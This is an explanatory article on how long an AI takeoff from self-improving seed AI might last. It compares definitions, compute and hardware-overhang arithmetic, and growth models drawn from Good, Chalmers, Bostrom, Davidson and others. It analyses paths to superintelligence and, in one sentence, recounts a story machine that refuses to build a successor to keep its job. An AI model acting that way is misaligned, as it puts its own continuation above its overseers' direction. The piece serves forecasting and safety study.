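# Centuries, decades or years: how long takeoff would last from a seed AI on existing hardware

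## Seed AI, takeoff and compute

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that can improve its own design or build more capable successors. Each improved system might also be better at making improvements, so repeated rounds could lead from human-level AI, which can do the cognitive work of a capable person, to superintelligence, which far exceeds the best humans in virtually every cognitive field. Writers on the subject call this transition takeoff. Estimates of its length range from hours to centuries.

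Much of the disagreement about how long takeoff would last is over whether a seed AI could start, and keep improving itself, on existing computers. A computer can copy software in seconds, but a new generation of chips needs new factories, which take years to build.

### Good's argument

The argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good and his 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good had sketched the idea as early as 1959, according to a timeline that Muehlhauser (2012) compiled in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which is close to what later writers mean by superintelligence. From there the reasoning takes four steps:

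1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, so it surpasses them at designing machines.
3. People designed the first such machine. A better designer than people can therefore design a better machine than that one.
4. The new machine is a better designer again, and the process repeats.

The third step is a little fuller here than in Good's own text; the philosopher David Chalmers spelled it out in *The Singularity* (2010). Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

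Good was partly answering B. V. Bowden, who said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine with only ordinary abilities would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that anyone able to build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for double the price. This claim matters because it implies that the engineering gap between human-level intelligence and superintelligence is small, but Good offered no calculation to support it.

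Good's four steps begin with a machine already far more intelligent than any human, which is where takeoff ends. About the period before that, he made only the remark about double the cost. Chalmers rebuilt the argument to start from a less intelligent machine. He distinguished AI (at least as intelligent as an average human), AI+ (more intelligent than the most intelligent human) and AI++ (as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse). Good's reasoning then supports the move from AI+ to AI++, since a machine only slightly better than the best human designers is enough to start it. The move from AI to AI+ needs a separate argument, which Chalmers based largely on the tendency of computer technology to advance.

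Hall (2007), in *Self-Improving AI*, pointed out that people might be able to build a mind equal to their own, and that mind might be able to build another, without either being capable of unlimited self-improvement. This suggests a further weakness in Good's argument, one that bears directly on duration and remains even if every machine designs a better one. If the best human designer scores 100 on some scale of ability, the first machine scores 110, and each later gain is half the one before, the next machines score 115, 117.5 and 118.75. Every machine is better than its maker, but none ever reaches 120. Good's premises therefore imply only that ability keeps rising, not that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, as he wrote. How high ability rises, and how fast, depends on the size of each gain and the time each one takes.

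### Where the term "seed AI" comes from

Eliezer Yudkowsky, not Good, introduced the phrase "seed AI". Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who helped found the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 7 September 1998 he announced *Coding a Transhuman AI* to a mailing list, with "The Art of Seed AIs" as one of its alternative titles and a section called "Seed AIs" listed in the table of contents. He credited the futurist Max More with provoking the work by disputing that human-level AI implies AI beyond the human level. In May 2000 he released *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* as a guide to building a "self-improving or 'seed' AI". His notice for the Foresight Institute, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, gives the plainest early definition, an AI that can understand and rewrite its own source code. In the glossary of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001),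 he widened this to an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement".

The idea of a program editing its own source code fits present AI systems less well than those of the 1990s, when much of a program's ability lay in rules and procedures that people had written by hand. A large language model such as Anthropic's Claude consists of a fairly short program and an enormous list of numbers, called parameters, which hold nearly all of its ability. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the parameters by adjusting them repeatedly until the model does better on its training material. A model that rewrote the short program might run faster, but it would probably not become much more capable.

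To get a much better model, a laboratory changes the training code, data or network structure, tests the changes in small experiments, and then uses the ones that worked in a large training run. AI can do part of the work at every stage. The process produces a new model and leaves the old one unchanged.

These are two different loops, and some definitions cover only one. The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, a community site where people discuss AI risk, requires a general AI that recursively rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Nothing that laboratories now do would meet this definition. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses "recursive self-improvement" more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He applies it both to an AI that improves its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system, whether people still do almost all of the work or none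 of it. One of his minor examples from the past is the use of AI to find a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, the operation that takes up most of the arithmetic in a neural network.

Good considered both loops. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not think this was a great obstacle, because such a machine could still improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

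The broad sense is the useful one for estimating how long takeoff would last, since either loop could carry AI from human level to superintelligence. But an estimate for one loop does not apply to the other. A program that edits itself needs only the machine it runs on and time to test the edit, while a model that builds its successor needs experiments, a training run and, at present, people to decide what to try.

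### Arrival date and takeoff duration

How long takeoff lasts, from human-level AI to superintelligence, is a separate question from when human-level AI arrives. Someone can consistently expect human-level AI in 2090 and a takeoff of a week, or human-level AI in 2028 and a takeoff of forty years.

People still confuse the arrival date with the length of takeoff, partly because the best-known forecasts are about arrival. Chalmers collected several of these. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. In 1993 the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge put greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil put human-level AI at 2030. Good's date passed without an ultraintelligent machine, which counts against his sense of how hard the first one would be to build but is no evidence about how fast things would move afterwards. Alan Turing made a guess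 about duration in 1951, which Muehlhauser also records. He thought that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", which is still untested.

Chalmers estimated the arrival of human-level AI separately from the takeoff that would follow. He expected human-level AI "before long", meaning within centuries, then AI+ "soon after" that, and AI++ "soon after" AI+. By "soon after" he meant within decades, although he thought "within years" would not be unreasonable. These estimates assumed that nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, prevented intelligent systems from using their abilities. Takeoff as defined above covers both of the later steps, so even his cautious estimate allows it to last for two successive periods of decades. He was more doubtful about arrival, and said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty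 years.

The length of takeoff also depends on the level of ability chosen as its starting point. Chalmers chose that of an average human. A writer who chooses that of a capable professional, or of the best researcher in a laboratory, will report a later start and a shorter takeoff for the same course of events. The starting point is hard to identify with present systems, which are far above most people at some tasks and below them at others.

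The two quantities are distinct but related. If human-level AI arrives late, the world will have had more time to build computers, so the first such system will have more of them to run on.

### Compute, training and running

Researchers measure computing work, or "compute", in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. A machine's speed is the number of FLOP it performs per second. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) takes a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, on a machine that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, and about four months on a machine ten times slower.

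A model needs compute for training and for running. Training sets the model's parameters. It is done once, and for a leading model it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running means using the trained model to answer a question or carry out a task, which takes a small amount of compute for each word the model produces.

As a rule of thumb, running an ordinary language model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and training it takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of training text. Training a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 99 days in a data centre sustaining 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The finished model would need only 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token, so the compute used to train it would be enough to produce 30 trillion tokens.

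The division is less clear than it used to be, because a growing part of training consists of letting a model attempt problems and reinforcing whatever led to success, which requires running the model a great many times.

### Hardware surplus

When the training run in this example ends, the data centre is still available. Suppose the model is human-level and one copy working at a person's pace produces 10 tokens per second. Each copy then needs 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second. The data centre supplies 7 × 10¹⁷, enough for 350,000 copies. A hardware surplus, which many authors call a hardware overhang, means having more installed computing power than one human-level system needs to run.

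Better software enlarges the surplus without new chips. Ord writes total AI labour as compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it, L = CA. If researchers find a way to run the same model with half the arithmetic, A doubles and the data centre can run 700,000 copies.

The example depends on the assumption about how much computation a human-level system needs. If the true figure is a thousand times higher, the same building can run only 350 copies. If it is a million times higher, the building cannot run even one at human pace, and there is no surplus. The estimate also counts only arithmetic, although chips spend much of their time moving data. Even 350,000 workers of ordinary ability are not a superintelligence. Ord makes a related point that models in which only efficiency grows describe a "labour explosion" but do not explain how more labour leads to greater intelligence.

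Whether there is surplus hardware when human-level AI arrives depends on whether the software or the hardware is ready last. Chalmers believed that software was the biggest bottleneck, because nobody had found the right algorithms. If so, hardware accumulates during the search, and the first human-level program has plenty of it available. Good imagined something closer to the opposite. He estimated that simulating all the neurons of a man, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would spend more than about a hundred million pounds before seeing a working machine. If hardware is the constraint, the first machine would use all the hardware its builders could afford. A second would have to wait for more money or cheaper parts, so takeoff would proceed at the speed of manufacturing.

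### Where matters stand in late 2026

AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct the work. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its AI model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code Anthropic was merging into its codebase as of May 2026. The company also said that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

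METR, an outside evaluation group, found that Anthropic develops its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026). METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version. By Ord's broad definition, this speedup means recursive self-improvement is already under way. Anthropic writes "We are not there yet", but it reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy.

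## How centuries, decades and years are defined

Two people can agree about every event in a takeoff and still disagree about how long it lasts, because they choose different events as its start or end. The best-known schemes also use the same words differently, with "centuries" meaning an arrival date in one and a duration in another.

### Chalmers and Bostrom

Chalmers allowed centuries for the arrival of AI and decades for each of the two later steps, to AI+ and then to AI++. He noted that some people would say "within days" or less for the last step. He added the three periods together and also described the whole path from 2010 to AI++ as "within centuries", allowing an extra century or so.

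Most of those centuries could pass before takeoff begins. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same word for takeoff itself. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he asked how long it would take to get from human-level machine intelligence to a machine that is radically superintelligent. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to that chapter, lists his three classes:

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries.
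- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

So anyone who cites Chalmers's "within centuries" in support of a slow takeoff has mistaken a date for a duration. His "within decades" is also an upper limit, while Bostrom's classes are ranges. A week-long takeoff, which would fall at the long end of Bostrom's fast class, would satisfy both of Chalmers's later premises. So would a 120-year takeoff made up of two sixty-year steps. Chalmers chose wide limits, which rule out very little, because he wanted premises that were conservative and still interesting.

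Chalmers and Bostrom also mean different things by "more intelligent". Chalmers assumed that intelligence and speed are independent, so a machine that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. On his definitions, a hardware surplus does not by itself carry AI to AI+, whether its owner runs 350,000 copies of a human-level system or one very fast copy. A reader commenting under *Superintelligence 6* took Bostrom to hold nearly the opposite view, that a machine with a computer's speed and memory, lacking only the quality of human thought, would be superintelligent as soon as it acquired that quality. Bostrom's interval would then have almost no length, and all the waiting would come before it, while on Chalmers's definitions the same machine would have just reached the start of the interval.

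### Hours, weeks and months

Yudkowsky gave his own figure in late 2008, in an online debate with Robin Hanson, an economist who doubted that any single AI project would race ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky expected a local jump in capability on "a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The jump would produce an AI far smarter than anything else around, able to deliver in a short time technology that would take people decades. He said only that it would begin "at some point" in the development of AI.

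The length of a takeoff is hard to define without a fixed starting point. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky expected takeoff to last from a few hours to a few years, depending on where the measurement began. If "a few" means three in both cases, the longer figure is almost nine thousand times the shorter.

A three-week takeoff falls between Bostrom's fast and moderate classes, and other writers define the labels differently. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt and Ord called a takeoff fast if it took months, weeks or days and slow if it took years or decades. A six-month takeoff is therefore fast for them, moderate for Bostrom and slower than what Yudkowsky described in 2008. A three-year takeoff is slow for them and moderate for Bostrom.

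Cotton-Barratt and Ord also offered a choice of endpoints: either AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, or a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. The second could come much later, because businesses have to adopt the systems and much productive work is physical. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that surveyed AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The 69 years between these arrival dates are a poor estimate of how long adoption would take, partly because they also reflect how the survey framed its questions. Even so, the choice of endpoint could make a large difference to how long takeoff is said to last.

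### Clocks that start before human level

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, started measuring takeoff from an earlier point than Bostrom did, because AI could transform an economy before it matches people at everything. He measured the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100% of them, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does, so it includes some of a plumber's work.

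"Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the engineering and workflow changes that the AI needs, and could make them within a year if they treated this as a priority, whether or not they have done so. AI can readily *perform* a task once it is good enough at it. It can readily *automate* the task only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it.

Davidson called the choice of 20% fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He estimated that automating 20% of human labour is worth roughly $10 trillion a year, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour. He acknowledged that the percentage would be hard to measure and that the economy has no fixed list of tasks, since new ones keep appearing. The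 result also depends on which tasks are counted. His simulations gave a median of 2.9 years for tasks in the general economy and 4.3 years for tasks in AI software and hardware research.

Davidson and Bostrom use "takeoff" for different periods. Davidson's ends when AI can do virtually all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, which is about when Bostrom's begins. The two periods barely overlap, so a short estimate for one does not contradict a long estimate for the other. Davidson estimated the later period separately and guessed that it would take less than a year.

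The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, measures takeoff from a milestone inside an AI laboratory. In the first version of its definition, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) measured the time from a "superhuman coder" to artificial superintelligence. A company has a superhuman coder when it can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

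Eight months later, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) began instead with an Automated Coder, which needs neither of the multiples of 30. AI coders working alone need only be as productive as the company's human coders would be without AI. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project described this as the point when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This milestone is easier to reach and so comes sooner, which made the interval from coder to superintelligence longer even for someone whose expectations had not changed.

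The 2026 update also measures takeoff to an earlier endpoint, top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's test for this is whether the AI could automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. The AI only has to do a tenth of these jobs at once, but it must be able to do any tenth using half of the country's AI compute.

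The last condition matters for a takeoff on existing hardware because an AI that only just met it would need about five times the country's entire AI compute to do all of those jobs at once. Takeoff would have ended by the AI Futures Project's definition but might not have by Davidson's, even though the AI would be more skilled than his definition requires. Any remaining wait would be for more chips or for software that needs fewer of them.

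Superintelligence itself is harder to define. The AI Futures Project requires the gap between the AI and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. For a narrower milestone, an AI superintelligent only at AI research, it gives the arithmetic in standard deviations, a statistical measure of spread:

s(AI) − s(top human) = 2 × (s(top human) − s(median human))

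Suppose the best researcher in a laboratory is 3 standard deviations above the median. The AI must then be 6 further up, at 9. In a normal distribution, about one person in nine billion billion is that able. Far fewer people than that have ever lived, so the project imagines drawing researchers from parallel Earths. The definition is exact, but nobody could test whether a system meets it by comparing the system with real people. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse sets a vaguer and probably higher standard.

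The 2026 forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. Chalmers similarly set aside wars and deliberate halts. Neither figure therefore allows for a government pause, and a ten-year pause during a takeoff would make it last ten years longer by the calendar.

### Definitions based on economic output

Defining takeoff by world output is tempting because economists measure output every year, which avoids arguments about what counts as human-level. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed such a definition, which the research group AI Impacts presents alongside Bostrom's. Under Christiano's definition, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3% a year, doubling takes 23 years.

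This criterion depends on which of two events comes first and sets no duration, so a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense could be over in less time than Bostrom's moderate one. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term for this reason. AI Impacts looked for historical cases of the fast pattern, in which output doubles over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found only two likely cases, both before 3000 BC, and the Industrial Revolution was not one of them.

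AI's output can also lag far behind its ability. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an economy in which AI improves gradually but remains too small a share of output to matter until shortly before it dominates. A simple calculation shows how sharp this effect is, assuming that AI starts at 0.1% of world output and everything else grows by 3% a year.

If the AI part triples every year, world output completes a four-year doubling after about 6.25 years, and the first one-year doubling begins about two months later. That is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. If the AI part quadruples every year, the first one-year doubling begins after about 4.6 years, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast. In both cases the AI part grows at a constant rate, with no jump and no feedback loop.

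Davidson also considered a measure based on output, the number of years between world economic growth of 5% a year and 30% a year. He liked that it was easy to measure, but AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy kept the effect on output small or delayed it.

| Scheme | Start | End | How the answer is expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers, first step | AI as intelligent as an average human | AI+, more intelligent than any human | Within decades, perhaps within years |
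| Chalmers, second step | AI+ | AI++, as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse | Within decades, perhaps within years |
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Radical superintelligence | Slow: decades or centuries. Moderate: months or years. Fast: minutes to days |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Some point in AI development | AI far smarter than anything else around | Weeks or hours |
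| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Near human-level AI | AI far beyond people in almost all areas, or doing almost all productive work | Fast: months, weeks or days. Slow: years or decades |
| Davidson | AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could readily automate 100% | Years |
| Christiano | A four-year doubling of world output | A one-year doubling | Which comes first |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Artificial superintelligence | Years |
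| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Automated Coder | Top-expert-dominating AI | Years |

### One curve, several durations

An invented example shows how much the choice of scheme can matter. Let 0 be the ability of the median professional and 1 that of the best human. Superintelligence is then at 3 by the AI Futures Project's rule. Suppose AI ability rises by half a point a year until it reaches the best humans, and then by a tenth of a point a year, perhaps because there is no better human work left to learn from. Suppose also that there are always enough chips to run the copies Davidson's definition requires.

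| Year | Score | Milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | −2 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks |
| 2031 | −1.5 | Automated Coder |
| 2034 | 0 | AI matches the median professional and could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks |
| 2036 | 1 | Top-expert-dominating AI |
| 2056 | 3 | Superintelligence |

Takeoff lasts four years by Davidson's measure (2030 to 2034) and five by the AI Futures Project's (2031 to 2036). By Bostrom's it lasts 22 years (2034 to 2056), which he would class as slow. By Chalmers's definitions, AI+ would arrive about two years after AI, and AI++ at least twenty years after that.

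Davidson's definition can also give the longer takeoff. If AI could automate 20% of tasks in 2030, reached human level only in 2055 and became superintelligent in 2057, takeoff would last 25 years by Davidson's definition and two by Bostrom's. Converting one figure into the other requires knowing the shape of the curve.

In this example, the duration depends more on the threshold for superintelligence than on the starting point. If superintelligence only had to exceed the best human by as much as the best human exceeds the median professional, its threshold would be 2 instead of 3, the date would be 2046, and Bostrom's takeoff would shrink from 22 years to 12. Moving the start up by the same one point, from the median professional to the best human, shortens the takeoff by only two years. A change in a threshold alters the duration by the size of the change divided by the speed of progress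 at that point, so a vague threshold makes the duration most uncertain where progress is slowest.

Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for only some of the disagreement among AI forecasters. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### "Soon" compared with what?

Hanson's objection to Chalmers applies to every row of the table. In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson argued that it is often not enough to say a development will come soon, and that it is more useful to say it will come quickly compared with some other process that matters. If he were told he would soon die of cancer, for example, it would matter to him whether the cancer would kill him before doctors found a cure, or before he had raised his children. He might not mind the cancer moving ten times faster than he expected if the other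 processes moved a hundred times faster.

He then applied this to superintelligence. He imagined that our descendants become more capable, live faster and follow each other at shorter intervals, so that the next 300 years bring as much change as the last 100,000. People living 100,000 years apart differ enormously in power, but each generation has had to deal mainly with the ones just before and after it, whose power was roughly comparable. If that remains true, Hanson saw no reason why the old ways of managing conflict between generations should fail, since they would only run faster. He accepted that they might fail if a single machine in a basement took over the world in a weekend, but he accused Chalmers of relying on that scenario while claiming to discuss any growth to superintelligence within centuries.

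Hanson had made a related criticism, that ordinary trends would lead to superintelligence anyway, and Chalmers had replied that Hanson ignored the "crucial temporal element". IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years. That might be enough for AI+, but it is much smaller than the difference between a human and a mouse. Cultural and economic growth took 100,000 years to produce a change of that size, and Chalmers saw no argument for expecting the next one within centuries. But growth has accelerated greatly before. The human population doubled about every 100,000 years among foragers and about every thousand years among farmers, and the industrial world economy has doubled about every fifteen years. Chalmers's reply addresses whether ordinary growth would be fast enough, but not the point about relative speed.

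A better reply is to accept Hanson's principle and examine which processes would speed up. His scenario compresses history by a factor of about 333. A thirty-year generation would shrink to about 33 days, and a person who lived for eighty years would see as much change as about 27,000 years brought at the old pace. Human lifespans and thinking speed would stay the same unless people changed their biology. People alive at the start would therefore share the world with hundreds of later generations, most of which would not be close to them in power.

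Hanson anticipated this by imagining a slow-growing society that preserves a few brains from each generation and revives them over the next thousand generations. He doubted that their presence would make conflict unmanageable. But the people left behind in his example are a tiny fraction of each generation, while in a takeoff they would be everyone now alive, including those who own the laboratories and run the governments.

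Calendar time is therefore a reasonable measure wherever the response depends on people. Cotton-Barratt and Ord preferred a slow takeoff because safety researchers would know what sort of system they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. Public concern would also have time to spread, which could multiply the amount of work by hundreds. Some of this work has to happen in sequence, because one result builds on another, and adding researchers cannot remove the delay this causes.

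Hanson's point still holds for responses that AI can speed up. Suppose a government needs three years to write a safety rule and put it into force. A six-month takeoff would end with only about a sixth of that work done. If AI could cut the three years to two months by doing much of the drafting, testing and inspection, the government would have time for three rules, one after another, during the same takeoff. Drafting and testing might well speed up that much, but ministers would still have to read the rule and agree to it, and elections would come no more often than they do now.

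## How cycle length and gain per cycle set the duration

Whatever start and end points a writer chooses, the length of takeoff depends on how much each improvement cycle adds to the AI's ability and how long each cycle takes. Ord calls the time for one cycle the "generation time", a term he took from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear reactions.

### Cycles of equal length

Suppose that superintelligence needs a thousand times the ability of a human-level system, on some numerical measure. David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) quotes two defenders of an intelligence explosion whose minimum target was a hundred to a thousand times human level. Ten doublings multiply ability by 1,024, so if each cycle doubles it, takeoff lasts ten cycles.

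| Generation time | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 200 years |
| 2 years | 20 years |
| 4 months | 3 years 4 months |

The gain per cycle can matter just as much:

duration = generation time × log(total gain) / log(gain per cycle)

With four-month cycles, a tenfold gain per cycle would complete takeoff in three cycles, or one year. A 10% gain per cycle would take 73 cycles, or more than 24 years.

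The first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, shows how much cycle length alone can affect the speed of growth. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a pile of uranium and graphite in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because splitting atoms release about 0.6% of their neutrons after a delay. With the same gain per cycle but no delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, about 1,200 times faster.

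AI development contains many loops with very different generation times. Ord estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, takes decades. Designing a better method of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions, can take seconds. But using seconds in the formula would be a mistake, because Ord expects an AI that keeps rewriting its own scaffold to run out of improvements soon unless somebody also improves the model inside it.

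### When each cycle is shorter than the last

Better AI might also shorten the next cycle. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, first set out what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that AI researchers design faster chips and then run on them. If the first doubling of chip speed takes two years, the researchers then think twice as fast and finish the second in one year. The third takes six months, and so on:

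2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, speed doubles after every "two subjective years of work", meaning two years as the AI experiences them. The first ten doublings take just under four years in total, and the tenth takes less than a day and a half. In the idealised model, infinitely many more follow before the four years are over.

With a floor of three months per cycle, the first four cycles last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and 3 months, or 3.75 years in all. The other six take three months each, bringing the total to 5.25 years. The floor adds only 15 months to the first thousandfold gain, but each later thousandfold gain takes two and a half years instead of almost no time.

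A floor of this kind appears whenever part of the cycle does not speed up. Thorstad takes an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues: if nine-tenths of a process can go faster and one-tenth cannot, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. If three months of each cycle are fixed, perhaps for manufacturing or testing, and only the other 21 months of the original two years shrink, ten doublings take six years.

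The three-month floor on cycle length matters more when each cycle adds little intelligence. Chalmers imagined each generation of machines being twice as fast and 10% more intelligent than the last. After ten generations, the machines are a thousand times faster but only 2.6 times as intelligent. A thousandfold gain in intelligence needs 73 generations, which would fit into four years if cycles could shrink forever. With the floor, it takes 21 years.

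The total time can also grow without limit even if each cycle is shorter than the last. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked on this in 1999 and 2003, as Ord recounts. Suppose the first cycle takes two years. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, ten cycles take 5.9 years, a million take about 29, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, infinitely many cycles take 3.3 years in total.

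### The growth exponent

Models of takeoff often replace separate cycles with smooth growth:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the starting pace and p is the growth exponent, which Ord writes as r. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. When p is 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. When p is below 1, doublings take longer and longer, but growth never stops. When p is above 1, doublings shorten so quickly that A becomes infinite at a finite date in the equation, which appears as a vertical asymptote on the curve.

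The table shows how long a thousandfold gain takes for different values of p. In every row, the initial growth rate is the same and would double A in two years if it stayed constant.

| p | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for a thousandfold gain | Vertical asymptote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Twice as long | About 2,900 years | None |
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 177 years | None |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 43 years | None |
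| 1 | The same | 20 years | None |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 10.8 years | 14.4 years |
| 1.5 | 29% shorter | 5.6 years | 5.8 years |
| 2 | Half as long | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |

Changing the exponent alone can shorten takeoff from centuries to decades or years. The speed explosion corresponds to an exponent of p = 2, since each doubling takes half as long as the last. It took four years rather than 2.9 because its AI researchers had to wait until the end of each cycle to benefit from their work.

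In Bostrom's similar equation, intelligence rises at a rate equal to optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design effort, and recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. If the AI supplies the effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential. If recalcitrance instead halves whenever intelligence doubles, p is 2. Thorstad reports that intelligence reaches infinity at 18 months in Bostrom's version of this second case.

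Bostrom based the second case on Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip roughly every two years, and assumed that chip designers achieved this with constant effort. Thorstad objects that the effort required rose about eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance went up. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit of gain, and transistor counts rose about three-million-fold over the same period, so recalcitrance fell a great deal. It fell slightly less than Bostrom assumed, which lowers p from 2 to about 1.8.

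Thorstad's better objection is that transistor counts do not measure intelligence. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess and Go ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. If an AI's skill as a designer also rises by a fixed amount each time its hardware doubles, the feedback loop soon becomes very slow. The chess result is ambiguous, however. Ord points out that a chess rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, based on the odds of winning. A steady rise in the rating is therefore exponential growth in those odds, and neither scale measures skill at designing AI.

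### Crowded researchers and harder ideas

Economists derive the exponent from assumptions about research. Ord starts from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for researchers' productivity. The exponent λ (lambda), which is at most 1, measures crowding. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. If it is 0.5, doubling them makes research only 1.4 times as fast, because some researchers duplicate each other's work or spend time coordinating.

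The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage rate at which the same researchers improve A falls by about 30% each time A doubles. Ideas have become harder to find in drug research, for example. According to Thorstad, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

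With a fixed number of human researchers, growth in this equation is always slower than exponential. AI researchers change that, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Substituting Ord's formula for AI labour, L = CA, with A as the efficiency of the software, gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So p = 1 + λ − β. When efficiency doubles, the larger AI workforce multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, while the greater difficulty of finding new ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

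The returns to software research, r, are the ratio of the same two exponents, λ/β. For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so each doubling of research labour supports r doublings of efficiency. r exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is also exactly when p exceeds 1.

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.5 and p is 1.2, and a thousandfold gain takes about 11 years from the starting pace used in the table. Swapping the two values lowers r to 0.67 and p to 0.8, and the gain takes 43 years. But the duration does not depend on r alone. With λ at 0.9 and β at 0.6, r is again 1.5, but p is 1.3 and the gain takes 8.4 years.

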